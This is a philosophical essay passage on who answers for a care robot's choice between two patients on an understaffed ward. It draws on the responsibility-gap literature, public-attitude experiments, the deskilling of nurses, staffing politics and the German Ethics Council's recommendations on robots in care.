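Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine harms someone and nobody is responsible. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), the worry goes back to Andreas Matthias. People usually trace a machine's errors to whoever designed, owned or controlled it, and Matthias argued that this is harder to justify when the machine has learned to do things none of them specified. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates a gap in culpability, where nobody is to blame, from a gap in accountability, where nobody can trace or explain what happened. Mr Hall's daughter could accept that nobody was to blame and still want an explanation.

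Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* defends a kind of responsibility that fits her request. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if he caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if he did nothing wrong. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took reasonable care, so blame would be unfair, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, which can be brief, that explains what happened, assures them that he was careful and perhaps includes an apology.

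Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Since the driver cannot undo the accident, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who thinks the driver isn't answerable because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. That dispute matters less on the ward, because somebody did use judgement when they chose the robot's rule or approved software that had learned one.

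The comparison is awkward because the lorry killed the child, whereas Mr Hall died of his illness while the nurse was with someone else. But Kiener presents his two conditions as enough to make a person answerable, and does not claim they are necessary. The hospital had admitted Mr Hall and agreed to look after him, so his daughter has a stronger claim to an answer than the child's parents had against a driver they had never met.

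When he turns to AI, Kiener finds too many responsible people. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to a self-driving vehicle's crash. On the ward, the contributors would include the robot's supplier, the manager who approved its rule for ties and whoever put one nurse on the rota. Each could truthfully tell Mr Hall's daughter that somebody else's decision mattered too, and she could spend months going from office to office. Before the robot starts work, the hospital should therefore decide who will meet families.

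The nurse is the easiest person to name as responsible. Coeckelbergh holds that a carer remains fully responsible as long as the robot is only a tool, but this can be unfair to her. If the rules allow her to override the robot, the hospital can blame her for not doing so, even if she had only three seconds to decide and no say in how it worked. Madeleine Elish, whose work on driving systems Danaher cites, calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

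The University of Twente's *designing robots with care* quotes van Wynsberghe asking, early in her work on care robots, who is responsible when a robot makes a mistake. Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, considers whether the robot itself could be partly answerable. He divides answerability into a subjective side, the reasons of whoever acted, and an objective side, how comprehensible and morally sound the explanation is. He concludes that people can sensibly treat care robots as answerable, although the robots are not accountable as humans are.

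Suppose the robot's log shows that both patients had the same oxygen level and that the robot sent the nurse to Mrs Reyes because her bed was four metres closer. The daughter can understand this explanation and still think the reason is poor, or she may accept that distance was as good a way as any to break a tie. The log is useful because a nurse may not remember exactly what she saw. But Kropf concedes that current systems can be sincere only in a minimal sense, and a programmed apology would make many relatives angrier. If the daughter thinks the reason was bad, she needs to tell a person who can change the rule.

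In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the machine's lack of transparency and control a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people often lack knowledge and control of their own behaviour too. The nurse may not know why she turned left. They consider the distinctive problem to be a "vulnerability gap", which *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project outline from Technomoral Futures, describes as an imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. Mr Hall's daughter can make a nurse feel ashamed or want to do better, but nothing she says can trouble the robot. If she needs someone to be affected by what she says, a press officer reading from the log will not help much more than the robot would.

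### Danaher's defence of the gap

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them. Danaher argues that some are welcome, because handing certain choices to machines can spare people guilt and blame that do no good.

Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person can meet one obligation only by sacrificing another. He imagines a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Some philosophers deny that she faces a dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible and she cannot save both. Others say she should save the patient who stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher replies with a comparison from Williams. Someone who believes he married on a Friday gives up that belief completely when the calendar shows it was another day. Someone who wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, and chooses Aruba, may still want New York.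 Danaher argues that moral conflicts are like the second case, so the doctor will still feel that she failed the patient she didn't save.

Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They may persuade themselves that there was no conflict, which spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. They may take responsibility and live with the regret, which develops their moral agency but exposes them to harsh and unfair blame. Or they may pass the choice to somebody else, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. But this may only move the distress, as it does when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher argues that a machine can take over the choice without suffering. This relieves people of the burden only if nobody traces responsibility back to a person afterwards.

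The nurse on the night ward has reason to want the robot to choose. If it sends her to Mrs Reyes, nobody expects her to have compared two lives in three seconds, and she does not have to wonder for years whether she preferred Mrs Reyes for being friendlier that evening. Critical-care staff suffer from such choices. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, cite research on health workers' distress during the COVID-19 pandemic and raise the possibility that medical AI could reduce it. The robot might not reduce this nurse's distress, though, because she still has to hear Mr Hall and run the other way.

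If both patients are equal in every respect that matters, tossing a coin would work as well as using a robot, and a patient's daughter would find it easier to understand. Danaher accepts that lotteries are sometimes right, as when sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. He thinks machines are more useful when many considerations are relevant and unevenly balanced, as in dividing money among hospitals. That is sensible, but it means the best case for machines is not at the bedside. A finance committee has weeks to explain its choice and could fairly bear more of the responsibility than a nurse who has seconds.

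The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation removes any responsibility. Danaher discusses a version of Di Nucci's example, in which hospital managers let a machine allocate resources and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the later choice goes badly, just as the farmers aren't to blame for the arbitrator's ruling. He adds that people should not bear so much responsibility for tragic choices. But both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, while Mr Hall probably didn't know that the robot had a rule, which weakens the comparison.

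Managers who leave one nurse with thirty patients could also abuse the argument by calling every choice she faces tragic and saying that the machine made it. Danaher wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic. He also suggests that social insurance could compensate victims of serious unexpected harm without anyone having to prove fault. These are good safeguards, but somebody still needs to explain the staffing, because even if the choice between Mr Hall and Mrs Reyes was tragic, leaving one nurse on the ward may have been an ordinary decision about money.

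Danaher is least convincing on secrecy. Programmers often have to state exactly how much each consideration counts, and making a tragic choice explicit can make it more painful. He replies that people can also design systems that do not reveal how they balance competing values, and that this is sometimes preferable. Such secrecy may protect the staff, but it leaves Mr Hall's daughter with no reasons for the choice.

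The hospital can keep most of the benefits of his proposal without the secrecy. The lorry driver owes the parents an answer although he did nothing wrong, so a person can be answerable without being to blame. The hospital could therefore fix a rule for ties, publish it, promise not to discipline a nurse who follows it, and send a manager to explain it to the family. The manager may find the meeting painful, but he will have had time to prepare. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* goes further and proposes that people take the responsibility on themselves and share it. Its proposal covers a radiologist who defers to a system he cannot check, so it would also cover a nurse who follows a robot, though sharing would relieve her only if the others came to the meeting too.

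### What the public objects to

In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines cannot fully think or feel. The aversion appeared even when the decisions turned out well, and it was hard to remove.

The eight experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues had 5,837 participants in total and asked about a decision much closer to the two patients. Participants judged a human or an AI doctor who either withdrew life support, mostly from an unconscious or comatose patient, or kept it on. They approved less of withdrawal when the AI made the decision. The researchers then varied the details:

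| What the researchers changed | Did people still judge the AI more harshly than the human? |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended withdrawal and did not make the final decision | Yes |
| The doctor kept life support on | No |
| The doctor actively ended a patient's life, for instance at the patient's request | No |

The first result suggests that hospitals may not avoid the problem by calling the machine an adviser. The last suggests that people do not object to every decision about death that involves a machine. Laakasuo and colleagues think the patient's autonomy explains this, which fits their earlier finding that people approved of robot nurses that respected a refusal. In two further experiments, beliefs that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself accounted for part of the difference. In a separate study Laakasuo and colleagues cite, 30 physicians were unwilling to accept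 an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons, and said that a physician should make the final decision.

The experiments compare how people judge machines and human doctors, but they don't establish which judgement is correct or whether delegation is wrong. People who object because they think the machine is incompetent may already be wrong about its competence, and their objection should weaken when the machine does better than doctors. Those who object because it cannot explain itself have a better point, but it applies equally to a doctor who won't give reasons. People may also be too lenient towards human doctors.

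The cases also differ from ranking because withdrawing life support affects one patient, while leaving Mr Hall helps Mrs Reyes. People who dislike a machine's decision to let one patient die might accept it if it saved another. Still, a hospital has practical reasons to take this dislike seriously. Relatives who believe that a computer decided to let their father die may not trust the staff with their mother. The hospital could reduce that risk by telling patients about the robot's rule when they are admitted and can still object.

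### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned with how delegation affects the people who delegate. She thinks people acquire moral skills by practice, and that caring for others shapes the carer as well as helping the person cared for. Danaher takes from her the worry that people who delegate too readily will let their moral "muscles" waste away, and may then delegate choices that are not tragic.

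When a nurse ranks needs, she practises distinguishing a frightened patient from a dangerously ill one, noticing when she is favouring someone, and telling a patient that he has to wait. Suppose she settles 20 conflicts a shift, 19 of them easy and one close. If a robot takes the easy ones, she still settles the close one but loses 95 per cent of her practice. An experienced nurse could rely for some years on what she already knows, but a new nurse would face the hardest choices without having learned from the easy ones.

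Danaher would divide the work the other way round, with machines making the tragic choices. Nurses would then keep their practice at easy comparisons but lose the choices that demand most of them. He acknowledges this drawback of delegation and says that the right balance will vary between societies and individuals. His division seems better for training but worse for answerability, because the families of patients who died would more often find that no person had chosen.

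The evidence for a loss of moral skill is indirect. Danaher cites several studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation to save effort. They suggest that a nurse given a ranked list will often stop making her own ranking, but they do not establish that she would rank patients worse without it. Researchers could test this by giving the same written cases to nurses on wards with and without such a system, then repeating the test after two years. They would also have to observe how the nurses speak to patients who wait, because written cases cannot test that.

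A fair objection to worrying about nurses' skill is that if the robot ranks patients' needs more accurately, patients should not have to wait longer so that nurses can practise. Practice can also entrench bad habits, such as always leaving the difficult patient until last. But the hospital will need nurses who can rank patients when the system fails, so some practice also protects patients. On quiet shifts, nurses could write down their own order before they see the robot's and then discuss the differences, which would reveal the robot's mistakes as well as their own.

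### A better queue for too few nurses

Another objection is that the robot solves the wrong problem. The philosopher Mercer Gary argues that critics of care robots must take account of a wider crisis of care with economic and political causes. When governments underpay nurses and hospitals leave posts empty, more patients compete for each nurse. A robot that ranks those patients well can make the shortage look unavoidable, a condition to be managed as efficiently as possible.

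The way governments have promoted the technology gives this some support. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) quotes a 2018 research directive from the federal education ministry that presents robots as a source of relief, on the assumption that care needs will rise while the shortage of nurses grows. In 2017, Germany had about 3.4 million people in need of care, 1.15 million staff in care services, and four to five million family carers. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) likewise records that people cite staff shortages to justify spending on nursing robots. Nurses' pay and the number of patients each nurse has to look after are partly political choices, unlike the number of old people.

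A good queue could hide these choices. Suppose that before the robot arrived, ten patients a month came to harm while waiting, and the nurses complained until the managers promised two more posts. The robot reduces the number to four, and the managers cancel the posts. Filling them would have reduced the number to one, but the managers can still truthfully report that patients are better off than before.

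The objection gives the hospital a reason to publish how long patients wait as well as how well the robot ranks their needs. It does not show that the hospital should do without the robot tonight, because that would leave six patients a month worse off. If the records show that somebody with an urgent need waits more than twenty minutes on most nights, that is good evidence for hiring another nurse. Managers will not always want to publish these figures, so a regulator or the nurses' union should have access to them.

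### What carers report

Carers may see the matter differently from philosophers who worry about them. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Each rated four kinds of robot online, in random order: those that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people move about.

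The caregivers generally judged the robots favourably, especially for logistical and physically demanding work. They expected less work, less risk and more autonomy for patients. They also worried that the robots might be unreliable or lack human supervision, and that carers might lose their jobs. Caregivers in the different countries shared many of these concerns but understood and ranked them differently.

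This is a reason to relieve carers of lifting and fetching, and it supports Kittay's view that carers have claims of their own. It is a much weaker reason to relieve them of choosing between patients, because none of the four robots makes that choice. The robot that monitors vital signs comes closest, because its alarms influence where a nurse goes next. The caregivers were also rating descriptions in a survey, and they may rate a robot lower after working with one for a month.

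Research from inside care homes is less encouraging. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) used Tronto's four elements of care to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential homes for older people. They chose studies that reported the experiences of both residents and carers. They found that robots could augment care but were less attentive than human carers. The robots also sometimes burdened carers and could restrict their ability to care well, and could not yet look after residents without a carer's help.

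A robot can therefore add to the work it was meant to reduce. If it saves a carer 40 minutes of fetching but she spends 50 minutes starting it, moving it and explaining it to residents, she has ten fewer minutes to spend with them. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often this happens, since they left out purely quantitative studies. The newest studies in their review date from early 2022, and later robots may need less help. Their main proposal is that designers work closely with carers, which would still be a good way to find out whether a robot saves time before a home buys several.

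The case for relieving carers is strongest for work that wears them out and gives patients little. In research that the German Ethics Council cites, professional nurses welcomed technical help with heavy physical work and record-keeping but were critical of it in social and emotional care. The public makes a similar distinction. In a representative German survey, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, 65 per cent approved of one that helps people up after a fall, and half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. Comparing needs is hard to place on this scale because it requires no intimate contact, but the patient who has to wait may care a great deal about who decided.

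### The German Ethics Council on good care

The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, considered the use of robots in caring for older people and for younger people with severe, lasting disabilities. It avoids the term "nursing robot" because the term suggests that a machine could be a nurse's equal or replace her. In the Council's view, only persons can act morally and bear responsibility, because only they can choose their goals responsibly. A robot may find an unexpected way to reach a goal people have set, but the Council would not want it to choose its own goals even if engineers could make that possible.

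Some of their recommendations bear directly on Mr Hall's case. One is that it should always be clear which people or institutions are responsible for the proper use of a robot. Another is that anyone it harms should be reliably compensated, for example through strict liability that a company cannot disclaim. These measures would give his daughter somebody to ask and, if the robot had caused the harm, a way to claim damages without working out which engineer was at fault. But both measures concern proper use and safety, and a robot that correctly follows a rule for ties has not malfunctioned. The hospital would still have to decide that explaining the rule is part of its responsibility.

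The German Ethics Council recommends that managers consider nurses' practical experience before they introduce robots, and that nurses' training cover the technology and its ethical implications. It also says that spending on robots must not lead to cuts elsewhere in care or replace efforts to improve carers' working conditions, such as better pay, more staff and less pressure of work. This answers part of the structural objection, but the recommendations are not binding, and a ministry can formally accept them and still leave vacancies unfilled.

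The members also want evidence that a robot improves the quality of care before it becomes standard, and guidelines that specify which care tasks technology may take over and which should stay free of robots. They do not say which group the choice between two patients belongs to. But they regard nursing as essentially an interaction between people, and they want carers to discuss with each patient what a robot would change and what he would prefer. Mr Hall could have learned from such a discussion, when he was admitted, how the ward decides whom to help first.
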